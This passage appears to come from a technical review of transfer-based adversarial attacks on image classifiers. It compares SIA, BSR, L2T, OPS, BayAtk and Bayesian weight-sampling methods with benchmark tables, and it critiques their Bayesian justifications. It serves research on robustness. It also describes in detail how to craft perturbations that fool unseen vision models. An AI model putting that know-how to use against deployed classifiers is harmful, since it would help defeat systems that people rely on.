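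The blocks stay in place, which preserves what Wang, Zhang and Zhang call the structure of the image. A dog's body remains between its head and its tail, so people and networks can still recognise the animal. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) instead shuffles the blocks and rotates them, so the dog's head may end up beneath its tail. This is meant to make attention heatmaps, which show the image regions that a decision depends on, more consistent across models.

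The evidence conflicts on whether BSR transfers worse than SIA, as it should if an intact layout were essential. In the benchmark, which uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, BSR is about three points better on average. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran both attacks on Inception-v3 with 21 copies each, and SIA did better on all ten victims, by 4 to 18 points. But they cut the image in the same number of places for every attack, using the number that worked best for their own method, so BSR might have done better with a different number.

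### Letting the attack choose

In the attacks described so far, researchers picked the transformations by hand. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, argue that the best choice changes during an attack. They tried five operations (cropping, rotating, shuffling, scaling and mixing) on a handful of images and counted how many of nine victim models each result fooled. The best operation differed from image to image. On average, shuffling did best in one-step attacks, but cropping beat it in two-step attacks. Some combinations made the attack less effective because they destroyed too much of the image. With five operations and ten steps, there are almost ten million possible sequences, far too many to try.

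Their method, Learning to Transform (L2T), maintains a probability $p_k$ for each of 100 operations. At each step the attacker draws ten pairs of operations from these probabilities, applies each pair to the image, averages the ten gradients and updates the image. Then the attacker updates the probabilities:

$$p_k \leftarrow p_k + \rho \sum_{l} \ell_l\, \frac{\partial P(\varphi_l)}{\partial p_k}$$

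Here $\varphi_l$ is the $l$-th pair, $\ell_l$ is the surrogate's loss on the image the pair produces, and $\rho$ is a learning rate of 0.01. The probability of drawing the pair, $P(\varphi_l)$, is the product of its two operations' probabilities. For a pair of different operations $a$ and $b$, the derivative of $P(\varphi_l)$ with respect to $p_a$ is $p_b$. An operation therefore gains probability each time the attacker draws it, and gains more when the loss is high.

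The sampling distribution is updated during the attack to favour transformations that produce a high loss. It is not a Bayesian posterior, because the update does not use evidence about which transformations resemble the victim models. A high loss may mean that the perturbation survived the transformation, but it may also mean that the transformation made the object hard to recognise with or without the perturbation.

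By contrast, an older attack, ATTA, trains a network to produce the transformation that weakens the perturbation most, then optimises the perturbation to withstand it. In the benchmark, ATTA averages 40.2% and L2T 76.4%. The two attacks differ in many other ways, but favouring the hardest transformation has clearly not been enough for good transfer.

Zhu and colleagues compared L2T with choosing operations at random. Depending on the surrogate, average success rates were 43% to 65% with random choice and 79% to 96% with L2T. They concluded that random sampling cannot find good sequences. They also removed one category of operations at a time from the pool of ten, and a few categories evidently account for much of the success. Removing scaling lowered the success rate by 23.5 points, while removing mixing and translation lowered it by only 3.1.

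### A variational attack

*Enhancing adversarial transferability via transformation inference* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of operations with a generative model. Its attack, TVIA, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over short numerical codes, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. Each draw gives a slightly different image, so the attacker gets a range of transformations without having to specify them. TVIA widens the sampling for more variety. To keep the gradient's direction stable, it then blends each decoded image with the original and adds noise.

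TVIA is closer to Bayesian inference than the other attacks here. Variational inference uses a simpler distribution to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute, and the encoder outputs such an approximation. But this posterior is over codes that could explain the image, and it contains no information about which networks the victim might be. Widening the sampling also moves the draws away from the posterior that the autoencoder learned.

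Hu and colleagues report that TVIA had a higher average success rate than all earlier attacks on three datasets, and a rate of 95.8% from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. The 95.8% is weak evidence of TVIA's rank, because attacks transfer easily between these two models. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Liu and colleagues tested six other attacks on the same pair, and all reached between 91.5% and 96.4%. From Inception-v3 to ViT, those six attacks reached only 43% to 61%.

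### Sampling operators and perturbations together

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, combine image transformations with the sampling of nearby points. Their attack has the unwieldy name of operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation (OPS). At each step the attacker draws several random perturbations $\delta$ from boxes around the current image, with half-widths from 0.5ε to 3ε. For each one the attacker then draws several operators, which are chains of one to four simple transformations. The pool of transformations includes SIM's brightness scaling, DIM's resizing and common ways of altering training images. The attacker averages the gradients of

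$$L\big(op(x^{adv}+\delta)\big)$$

over all the combinations, together with the gradient at the unaltered image. With five perturbations and five operators for each, a step takes 26 gradient evaluations.

The justification is a version of the argument that transformed copies act as extra models. Guo and colleagues argue that victim models lie close to the surrogate in the space of all functions that could classify images, so an attacker should use transformations and perturbations to sample the surrogate's neighbours.

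The argument is weaker than it sounds because the distance between two models is defined as the difference between their average losses on ordinary data. Two networks with equal average loss are at distance zero even if they fail on entirely different images. The victims are "near" the surrogate only in the sense that all of them are accurate. The definition doesn't imply that a resized or noisy version of the surrogate shares a victim's weaknesses.

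OPS still gives strong results. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ViT as the victim, it succeeded on 58.7% of images with 26 gradients per step, against 51.6% for L2T and 42.5% for SIA. OPS chooses its operators at random, so random choice must work better than Zhu and colleagues concluded. The set of available operators and the number of samples averaged must also matter.

Guo and colleagues also found that, with very few samples, DIM and DEM do better than OPS for the same running time. They attribute this to most operators in the pool being less effective than DIM's resizing, which a small sample may not include.

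### The benchmark results

Wang and colleagues ran these attacks, apart from TVIA and spatial-invariance sampling, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and MI-FGSM as the base attack.

| Success rate, % | What varies between copies | Inception-v3 | ViT | Average of all 13 models | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 37.4 | 14.5 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| TIM | Position, approximated by a blur | 38.9 | 15.3 | 38.8 | 33.9 |
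| SIM | Brightness, from a fixed list | 52.1 | 24.5 | 47.9 | 43.5 |
| DIM | Size and padding | 57.1 | 27.5 | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| Admix | Added pictures and brightness | 67.7 | 32.5 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| DEM | Size, with several copies per step | 91.0 | 48.2 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| SSM | Noise and frequency strengths | 83.1 | 50.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| SIA | A separate change to each block | 83.1 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 68.8 |
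| BSR | Order and rotation of blocks | 90.8 | 54.3 | 74.0 | 71.9 |
| L2T | Pairs of operations, with learned probabilities | 90.7 | 63.2 | 76.4 | 74.5 |
| OPS | Chains of operations and added noise | 98.7 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 90.4 |

DEM, from 2020, only averages over resized copies of the image. Of the fifteen attacks listed after it in the benchmark, seven have lower averages, including Admix, ATTA and MaskBlock, which hides regions of the image and reaches 41.8%. AITL, which trains a network to predict the best combination of transformations for each image, ties with DEM at 68.1%, and SSM beats both by 0.6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer papers overlooked relevant baselines and so overstated their progress.

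The more elaborate attacks gain most on transformers. DEM and L2T are practically equal on Inception-v3, but L2T is 15 points ahead on ViT. Someone who tested only convolutional victim models could easily miss the difference.

OPS leads by a wide margin, which may be partly because it uses more gradients. It was tested with up to 901 gradient evaluations per step, while most other attacks in the table use 20 or fewer. With 901 evaluations, the success rate from ResNet-18 to ViT rose from 58.7% to 76.3%.

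### Is diversity the reason?

Most of these papers attribute their gains to more diverse copies, which they say lead to better transfer. Wang, Zhang and Zhang explicitly assume that this holds as long as the transformation does not harm the image's meaning. They tested the assumption with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing the features a trained network extracts from them. Among TIM, DIM, SIM and Admix, the attacks whose transformed copies differed more from the original also transferred better.

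SSM does not fit the trend, because its copies have an LPIPS value of 0.34, below DIM's 0.43 and SIM's 0.48, yet it beats both by about 20 points in the benchmark. The attacks also averaged different numbers of copies, from one for DIM to 15 for Admix, which could produce the same trend by itself. LPIPS here measures how far each copy is from the original, not how much the copies differ from one another. An attack that replaced every image with the same grey square would score high on this measure even though its copies would be identical.

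Liu and colleagues provide a better test because they give every attack the same number of copies. Their own attack cuts the image at two random places along its width and two along its height, then stretches some strips and shrinks others so that the total size stays the same. The blocks change shape but keep their order. The cuts must lie at least 35 pixels from the edge and 40 pixels apart.

Removing that restriction on the cuts makes the sampled transformations more varied but can weaken the attack, probably because unrestricted cuts sometimes produce thin strips that distort the object badly. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 30 copies per step, removing it lowered the average success rate on ten victims from 89.6% to 83.6%. When the attacker stretched the image in only one direction, the restriction made almost no difference.

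The paper's first version, from November 2025, attributed the attack's success to transformed copies that vary the attention heatmaps but keep the image's meaning. The July 2026 revision adds a slight random tilt and gives a new explanation based on the surrogate's first layers. Liu and colleagues divide the surrogate into a front end, which extracts features, and a back end, which classifies them. Each transformed copy produces a different response in the front end, so the back end acts on an implicit ensemble of responses. On this account, useful transformations must produce responses that vary in similar ways across architectures, not just copies that look different. Liu and colleagues report that their transformations make the relationships among front-end responses more similar between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

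This could explain why SSM works so well with copies that look fairly similar to the original, since a small visual change may still alter early features substantially. The evidence is mostly correlational, though. The stretching operation and its settings stayed the same while the explanation changed, so the attack's success is not evidence for the newer explanation over the older one. A stronger test would compare transformations that look equally different from the original but produce different front-end responses.

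The revision's main comparison also gives every attack 21 copies. The table shows averages over ten or eleven victims, always excluding the surrogate.

| Average success, % | ResNet-18 surrogate | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-101 surrogate | ViT surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 78.5 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 83.7 |
| OPS | 80.6 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| Spatial-invariance sampling | 77.2 | 74.4 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
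| Block stretching with tilt | 88.7 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 85.9 |

With equal compute, OPS no longer dominates, and on Inception-v3 it is nine points behind SIA. Block stretching leads the next attack in the table by eight points on ResNet-18 but by only one on ResNet-101, and it falls slightly behind spatial-invariance sampling on ViT. Liu and colleagues tuned their settings on ResNet-18, using success against much the same victim models, which probably accounts for some of block stretching's lead there. They also designed the stretching with the square receptive fields of convolutional networks in mind, which ViT lacks. The variety and number of copies stay the same across each row, so neither can explain why the ranking changes with the surrogate.

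## What does it mean to put a prior on the attacked image?

Hiding a small part of an image is one more transformation that an attacker can average over. *Transferable Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Approach* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and presents it as a prior on the attacked image. The paper's attack, BayAtk, is a good test of what Bayesian language adds to an average over transformed copies.

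Fan and colleagues treat transfer as analogous to generalisation. People often limit overfitting in neural networks by penalising large weights, and a penalty on squared weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. An attack optimises pixels instead of weights, so Fan and colleagues ask which prior on the image would keep it from overfitting to the surrogate.

### Ordinary attacks as maximum likelihood

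Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its true label, $\delta$ the perturbation and $M$ the surrogate. Within the budget, the attacker looks for the $\delta$ with the lowest joint probability

$$p(x+\delta,\, y \mid M) = p(y \mid x+\delta,\, M)\; p(x+\delta \mid M)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability the surrogate gives the true label. Fan and colleagues use the second as the prior and describe it as the likelihood of the altered image appearing under the surrogate. Ordinary attacks lower only the first factor, which is the same as setting the second to 1 for every image. Fan and colleagues therefore interpret these attacks as maximum likelihood estimation with a constant prior.

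The earlier coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four. After two heads, maximum likelihood picks the loaded coin, which produces two heads with probability 0.56, against 0.25 for the fair one. Someone who knew that nine coins in ten are fair would multiply each probability by its prior, 0.1 for loaded and 0.9 for fair, get about 0.06 and 0.23, and pick the fair coin. If both coins were equally common, the prior would not change the choice. Fan and colleagues hope that a well-chosen prior will likewise stop an attacker from relying too heavily on one surrogate.

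### Model-specific and cross-model features

To choose the prior, Fan and colleagues divide the features that networks detect into cross-model features, which many networks learn, and model-specific features, which only one learns. An attacker can take a shortcut by disrupting model-specific features, which fools the surrogate but hardly affects the victims. The paper illustrates the difference by measuring how sensitive two networks are to each region of one photograph. Both are sensitive to the centre, but ResNet-50 is also sensitive to a spot in the upper left corner and DenseNet-121 to one in the lower right.

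They then model the surrogate's probability for the true label as a sum over features:

$$M(x)[y] = \sum_i f_i\big(h_i^{\top}x\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is a feature, $h_i^{\top}x$ measures how strongly the image contains it, and $f_i$ is a function that only rises or only falls. The victim has the same form, with $t_i$ in place of $f_i$. Feature 1 is specific to the surrogate, so $t_1$ hardly changes when the image contains more or less of it. Fan and colleagues argue that the cross-model part of the surrogate's gradient is therefore better aligned with the victim's gradient than the model-specific part.

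A "transferability-promoting prior" has two definitions. Under the strict definition, the prior directs the attack to disrupt only cross-model features. An attacker who cannot see the victim model cannot identify those features, so the relaxed definition requires only that the attack disrupt a broader range of features more evenly. Meeting the relaxed definition does not guarantee progress towards the strict one. An attack that disrupts features more evenly also uses some of its perturbation on model-specific features, and if there are many of those, it may have little effect on victim models.

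The intuition behind the relaxed definition predates it. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) drops random pixels from several copies of an image and averages the gradients of the surrogate's internal features. Without using any prior, the paper argues that features belonging to the object survive this damage, while model-specific ones cancel out.

### Removing pixels and regions

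Fan and colleagues propose two priors. Pixel-level removal sets one randomly chosen colour value to zero. Region-based soft removal cuts the image into a 14-by-14 grid, picks one square at random and multiplies all its values by the same random number between 0 and 1. They also test a hard version that blanks the square.

A made-up example of an image with four regions shows what averaging over such copies can do. The numbers are the surrogate's probability for the true label under two possible perturbations, so a lower number is better for the attacker.

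| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Region 1 removed | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Region 2 removed | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Region 3 removed | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Region 4 removed | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Average of the four masked copies | 0.24 | 0.06 |

An ordinary attack prefers A, which depends entirely on region 1. An attack that averages over the masked copies prefers B.

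BayAtk adds a weight to each copy, equal to the surrogate's probability for the true label. Fan and colleagues reason that a copy the surrogate still recognises confidently contains more information about the object, so attacking it is more useful. The full attack begins with a random perturbation, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel value. It then repeats these steps ten times:

1. Draw 20 masks $m_i$ and multiply the current image by each, pixel by pixel, to get 20 copies $(x+\delta)\odot m_i$.
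2. Compute the surrogate's probability for the true label on each copy.
3. Multiply each probability by its weight $c_i$, which is the same probability treated as a constant, and average:

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} c_i\, M\big((x+\delta)\odot m_i\big)[y]$$

4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to $\delta$ and move every pixel value by 1.6/255 against its sign.
5. Clip $\delta$ to the budget of 16/255.

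The published algorithm uses 200 gradient evaluations per image and no momentum.

### Results on undefended models

Fan and colleagues tested BayAtk on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four surrogate models. The table gives their success rates, averaged over five convolutional victim models and the same four types of transformer as in the benchmark. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, was the strongest of the earlier attacks they tested.

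| Average success, % | MI-FGSM, convolutional | BSR, convolutional | BayAtk, convolutional | BSR, transformers | BayAtk, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 surrogate | 44.4 | 90.6 | 94.0 | 57.9 | 63.6 |
| Inception-v4 surrogate | 47.5 | 91.5 | 94.4 | 59.9 | 65.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 surrogate | 50.2 | 89.4 | 92.8 | 68.7 | 74.8 |
| ResNet-152 surrogate | 63.4 | 93.7 | 95.6 | 65.3 | 71.1 |

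BayAtk beats BSR by two to three points on convolutional victim models and by about six on transformers. The gap is widest on ViT, at 10 to 13 points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, BayAtk leads BSR by about four points on each of three victim models. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues does not include BayAtk among its transformation attacks, so it can't be used to compare BayAtk with L2T or OPS.

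The ablation adds the components one at a time, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. It starts from the basic iterative method, also called I-FGSM.

| Success rate, % | Inception-v4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 21.7 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| With pixel-level removal | 54.5 | 44.8 | 42.2 |
| With hard region removal | 90.7 | 88.2 | 83.5 |
| With soft region removal | 95.8 | 94.4 | 88.2 |
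| With soft region removal and weighting | 97.0 | 95.6 | 89.7 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the first two changes. Soft removal adds about five points to hard removal, and weighting adds little more than one.

Fan and colleagues also checked whether BayAtk disrupts images more evenly. They subtracted the original image from the adversarial one, added up the differences in each cell of a 14 by 14 grid, and took the standard deviation of the 196 sums. They call this the oddness score, and a lower score means a more even perturbation. BayAtk lowers the average score over 100 images from 0.615 to 0.282 on ResNet-50, from 0.584 to 0.287 on ResNet-152 and from 0.560 to 0.322 on Inception-v3.

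The score tests the relaxed definition only loosely, because it measures changes to pixels while the definition concerns features. If the differences keep their signs, as the description suggests, strong positive and negative changes that alternate within a region cancel out, and the region counts as almost undisturbed. The comparison also covers only I-FGSM and BayAtk. Without scores for BSR and other strong attacks, it is hard to tell whether evenness is associated with better transfer or is a by-product of BayAtk's masks.

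### Problems with the derivation

Fan and colleagues' success rates could be accurate even if their explanation is wrong. The following objections come from analyzing their equations and settings, and the paper does not discuss them.

The most basic problem is a change of meaning in the middle of the proof. To show that pixel removal promotes transfer, Fan and colleagues write

$$p(y \mid x+\delta, M)\; p(x+\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x+\delta)}\big[p(y \mid x+\delta, M)\big]$$

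The left side multiplies two numbers for one image, while the right side averages over many images. In the invented example, the average for perturbation A is 0.24, but the product would be 0.02 times the probability of that image itself. BayAtk never computes that probability, and an ordinary classifier could not supply it, because it gives the probability of labels for an image, not the probability of the image. The paper's expression for its prior $p(x)$ is a masked image, $x \odot m_l$. The "prior" is thus a distribution over masks that the attacker fixes in advance, and BayAtk averages over transformed copies in the same way as Expectation over Transformation.

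A literal prior would also have the wrong effect. The attacker minimises the product, so between two images that fool the surrogate equally well, they would choose the one with the lower prior probability. In the coin example, by contrast, a high prior probability counts in favour of a hypothesis.

However, favouring improbable images may help attacks transfer. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes research suggesting that adversarial examples from regions with few natural images transfer better, and an attack that moves images towards such regions. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) also tries to move an image away from the distribution of its original class. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so the paper uses a technique from generative models to work with its gradient. A literal prior on the image would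 need something similar, which random masks do not provide.

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses a real product of distributions rather than an average like BayAtk's. It multiplies a distribution around the original by one that depends on the attacked classifier, so its adversarial examples concentrate where the two overlap. An image that is very improbable under either distribution is improbable under the product, whereas a low value under one mask doesn't necessarily make BayAtk's average over masks low.

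The argument about features contains a smaller error. Fan and colleagues state that $t_i$ is much smaller than $t_1$ for the cross-model features, but their premise is that feature 1 barely affects the victim, so $t_1$ should be much smaller than $t_i$. As printed, the inequality would support the opposite of their conclusion. Reversing it fixes the argument, provided that the shared features push both models in the same direction. But the conclusion is then nearly a tautology, because a feature that hardly affects the victim can contribute little to the victim's gradient.

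### The size of the correction

The proof continues with an approximation. Write $s_i = h_i^{\top}(x+\delta)$ for the strength of feature $i$, and $K$ for the number of colour values in the image. Averaged over all the ways to remove one value, the contribution of feature $i$ is about

$$f_i(s_i) - \frac{1}{K}\, s_i f_i'(s_i)$$

Fan and colleagues describe the second term as a counteracting force that keeps the attack from concentrating on a few features. A 299 by 299 colour image, the usual input of Inception-v3, has 268,203 values, so $1/K$ is about 0.0004%. They recognise that a large $K$ weakens the effect, which is why they move from pixels to regions, but they still treat the jump from 21.7% to 54.5% as evidence for the pixel-level prior. A correction this small cannot by itself explain a gain of 33 points. Drawing 20 masks at each of ten steps removes at most 200 different values,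 less than 0.1% of the image.

The correction also does less for balance than the proof suggests. The slope of the expression above is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big) f_i'(s_i) - \frac{1}{K}\, s_i f_i''(s_i)$$

The first part shrinks every feature's influence by the same proportion, so it leaves the balance unchanged. Only the second part, which depends on how $f_i$ curves, can change the balance. Fan and colleagues assume that $f_i$ always rises or always falls, but this doesn't determine the sign of its curvature.

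Grouping pixels into regions raises $1/K$ to about 0.5% for 196 squares, but removing regions may still not change the attack. Fan and colleagues note that their assumptions hold when each region is a separate feature. In that case, blanking a region removes its term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. Averaging over 20 copies then multiplies each region's gradient by the share of copies in which the region is intact. Unless all 20 masks blank the same square, every share is positive and no pixel's gradient changes sign. The attack uses only the sign, so in this model hard region removal would leave every step unchanged. The confidence weights are also positive, so they would make no difference either.

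In a real network, removing one part of an object changes the response to the other parts, so the regions' contributions do not simply add up. This is how removing region 1 could undo perturbation A in the invented example. These interactions are the most likely reason that region removal works, so the explanation is again that transformed copies act as extra models. The $1/K$ account also does not fit the effect of grid size well, since the full attack succeeds on 95.8% of images with 49 regions and 94.6% with 3,136.

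### What else might explain the 33 points?

BayAtk differs from I-FGSM in its masks, but it also starts at a random point, uses 20 copies per step and minimises the true label's probability $p$ instead of maximising the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$. The paper does not report which of these settings changed in each row of the ablation.

The loss is an unlikely explanation. The gradient of $-\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $-p$. With one copy, dividing by a positive number does not change the sign, so raising the cross-entropy and lowering the probability give the same step, apart from rounding. With several copies, the choice of loss changes how much each copy counts. Compared with minimising $p$, cross-entropy gives a copy with $p = 0.1$ nine times the weight of a copy with $p = 0.9$. BayAtk's weighting does the reverse, which concentrates the attack on copies that the surrogate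 still classifies correctly. But copies that differ in a single colour value have almost the same $p$, so the weighting matters little for pixel removal.

The number of samples is not a convincing explanation either. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, zeroing one value moves the image by a distance of at most 1, so twenty almost identical copies should add little. Variance tuning, which changes every value by up to 1.5ε, moves the image by about 28. Blanking a whole square moves it by a comparable distance, about 18 if the values in the square are around 0.5.

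A random start may account for a few percentage points. The paper's first version, *MaskBlock* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2022), compares I-FGSM with PGD, which is essentially the same attack from a random starting point. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and GoogLeNet as the victim, I-FGSM succeeded 64.9% of the time and PGD 70.9%.

Momentum would explain the numbers better, although the published algorithm does not use it. With the same surrogate, MI-FGSM fools Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on 50.3%, 45.0% and 40.7% of images, while pixel removal fools them on 54.5%, 44.8% and 42.2%. If the masked attacks used momentum and the baseline did not, momentum would account for most of the 33-point difference. This is speculation based on the similarity of the figures, and only a rerun that changes just the mask could confirm it.

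The first version also reports much smaller gains from removing regions than the later ablation does. Blanking patches 56 pixels wide improves on I-FGSM by 13 to 20 points across twelve pairs of models, whereas hard region removal in the ablation gains 69 points on Inception-v4. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models, patch sizes and baselines differ. In the benchmark, MaskBlock adds only 3.5 points on average to MI-FGSM.

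### The same masks as a posterior

In 2022, Fan and colleagues had given masking a different Bayesian interpretation. They treated the image as the "model" and the surrogate as the "data", and replaced the ordinary objective with

$$\int p(y \mid x'+\delta)\; p(x' \mid M)\, dx'$$

The first version calls $p(x' \mid M)$ a posterior, where $x'$ is an image similar to the original. Since nobody can compute this posterior, the first version substitutes a uniform distribution over images near the original and uses masked copies as samples from it. Variational inference would normally add a penalty for the mismatch between the substitute and the prior, but the first version drops the penalty by assuming that both are uniform. The later version uses very similar masks but treats them as a prior instead of a substitute for a posterior. Neither version uses evidence to update the distribution of masks.

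The one substantive difference is that the 2022 formula masks only the original image and then adds the whole perturbation, while BayAtk masks both together. As a result, only BayAtk requires the attack to work with part of the perturbation missing, which is the point of the later argument about balance.

The 2022 paper also shows that DIM, TIM, SIM and Admix fit the same formula, each with its own transformation in place of the mask. Because the formula accommodates every transformation, it cannot be used to predict which one will transfer best. For practical guidance, Fan and colleagues separately add the requirements that a copy should look much like the original and that the surrogate's loss should be similar on both.

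An average over images can have a sound probabilistic basis. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), which is about defence, treats the corrupted input as an unobserved variable and averages the label's probability over its possible values. Applied to BayAtk, with $x'$ now a masked copy of the adversarial image, this gives

$$\int p(y \mid x', M)\; p(x' \mid x+\delta)\, dx'$$

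The second factor is the probability of drawing that copy. The expression is the average prediction of a surrogate that masks its input at random, and BayAtk's unweighted objective follows from it without a prior on the adversarial image. This derivation does not explain why fooling such a surrogate should help against other networks.

### Images, weights and perturbations

"Prior" and "posterior" can refer to three kinds of distribution in this literature. BayAtk's prior nominally ranges over images and in practice over masks.

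Other attacks put the prior on the surrogate's weights. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, start with a prior $p(w)$ over the weights $w$ and use the training data $D$ to update it by Bayes' theorem:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

Their attack averages over weights drawn from an approximation to this posterior. It also adds random noise $e$, drawn from $p(e)$, to the image, so it can sample both weights and inputs. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) had already used a Bayesian surrogate to craft transferable examples, although Fan and colleagues describe BayAtk as the first use of a Bayesian approach to study transfer.

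A third group of attacks puts the distribution on the perturbation itself. *Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning* (2024) introduces ANDA, which estimates this distribution from the path the optimisation takes. Wang and colleagues describe the method as approximating a posterior over perturbations.

| What the distribution ranges over | Example | What shapes it |
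|---|---|---|
| Images, in practice masks | BayAtk | The attacker's choice of grid and scaling |
| Weights of the surrogate | Li and colleagues | A prior and the training data |
| Perturbations | ANDA | The path of the optimisation |

Only the distribution over weights is based on a standard Bayesian update. That update gives more probability to weights that fit the training set, but the attacker still has to assume that the victim models resemble networks with such weights.

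## How does sampling the surrogate's weights work?

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order, so two runs produce different networks. Even an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training data does not know its weights. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* therefore treats these weights as a random draw, and the attacker looks for the perturbation that works best on average over the weights that training could have produced.

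### The victim as a draw from the posterior

The argument assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, the training set $D$ and a reasonable prior over the weights $w$, but cannot query the victim. Most training adds a penalty $\frac{c}{2}\|w\|^2$, called weight decay, to the average loss. This penalty implies a Gaussian prior with variance $1/(Nc)$ for $N$ training images, so the attacker only needs to know $c$ to work out the prior.

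The crucial step is the claim that ordinary training produces weights roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, $p(w \mid D)$. The paper cites earlier research in which the functions that training tended to find were also those with high posterior probability. It concedes that this is an empirical regularity without a definitive proof. If the claim holds, the best perturbation $\delta$ within the budget minimises the true label's average probability:

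$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \int p(y\mid x+\delta,\,w)\;p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

An attack on one surrogate replaces the whole posterior with a single point. The Monte Carlo version averages over $M$ sampled sets of weights:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(y\mid x+\delta,\,w_j),\qquad w_j\sim p(w\mid D)$$

In practice, attackers usually maximise the average loss instead. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) writes the two objectives as equal, but with the usual cross-entropy loss they can favour different perturbations. Suppose two sampled networks give the true label probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001 under perturbation A, and 0.05 each under perturbation B. B has the lower average probability (0.05 against 0.30) and almost certainly fools both networks, but A has the higher average loss (3.7 against 3.0)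 even though the first network still classifies the image correctly.

Averaging over weights need not increase the computation per step. An iterative attack can use a different sampled network at each step, so the averaging happens across steps.

### Independent training and Langevin sampling

The most direct way to sample is to train several networks from scratch. If the attacker copies the victim's training procedure, each new network is an exact draw from the distribution that produced the victim. Sampling from a posterior instead is meant to approximate these draws with less training.

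Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics does this by adding noise to training. With $U(w) = -\log p(D\mid w) - \log p(w)$ and learning rate η, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla U(w) + \sqrt{\eta}\,z$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and a random batch of images supplies an estimate of $\nabla U$. The gradient pulls the weights towards high posterior probability, and the noise stops them settling at one point. If the learning rate is small, the weights visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

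A single run could still stay near one solution. The cyclical version used in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* therefore raises the learning rate at the start of each cycle to move the weights elsewhere, then lowers it and saves a few samples. On ImageNet, adversarial examples made with fifteen samples, three from each of five cycles, transferred to other ResNet-50s about as well as those made with four to six independently trained networks, for less than half the training computation. It probably takes fifteen samples to match so few networks because samples from one run resemble one another.

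The gains extended to other convolutional architectures. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 4/255, Langevin sampling raised I-FGSM's success rate from 47.8% to 78.7% on another ResNet-50, from 23.4% to 61.5% on DenseNet-121 and from 12.8% to 31.1% on EfficientNet-B0.

### Samples near one trained network

A less compute-intensive approach starts from a trained network. *LGV* ("large geometric vicinity"; Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) continues training it for five to ten epochs (passes through the training set) at a constant, high learning rate and saves the weights four times per epoch. The learning rate is high enough to push the weights out of the basin where the original training left them. The attack then uses one saved network per step, in random order.

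The simplest alternative, which needs no training, is to add independent Gaussian noise to every weight of the original network. To first order, noise $e$ in the weights changes the attack gradient by $Be$, where $B$ contains the loss's mixed second derivatives with respect to pixels and weights. The gradient therefore varies only in directions that small weight changes can produce. Gubri and colleagues found that weight noise improves transfer within a narrow range of strengths, while random noise added directly to the gradient does not.

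*Ghost Networks*, an older attack, also creates variants of one network without training. It randomly switches off internal activations (dropout) and perturbs the skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block.

Gubri and colleagues compared these methods on eight convolutional victim models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and I-FGSM as the attack. They also averaged LGV's saved weights into a single network. The last column is calculated from their published results.

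| Success rate, % | Another ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception-v3 | Average of 8 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 45.3 | 17.5 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| Gaussian noise around it | 60.6 | 22.9 | 6.6 | 31.4 |
| Ghost Networks | 63.9 | 24.8 | 6.8 | 33.6 |
| LGV's weights averaged into one network | 84.9 | 44.2 | 12.2 | 50.3 |
| Gaussian noise around that average | 90.2 | 49.9 | 13.5 | 55.8 |
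| LGV's saved networks, one per step | 95.4 | 69.3 | 25.3 | 70.9 |

More than half of LGV's gain comes from moving to a better set of weights. Attacking only the averaged network raises the average success rate by 27 points. Adding Gaussian noise to its weights raises the rate by 5.5 more points, and attacking the saved networks instead adds another 15. The differences between the saved networks must therefore contain useful information that independent noise lacks.

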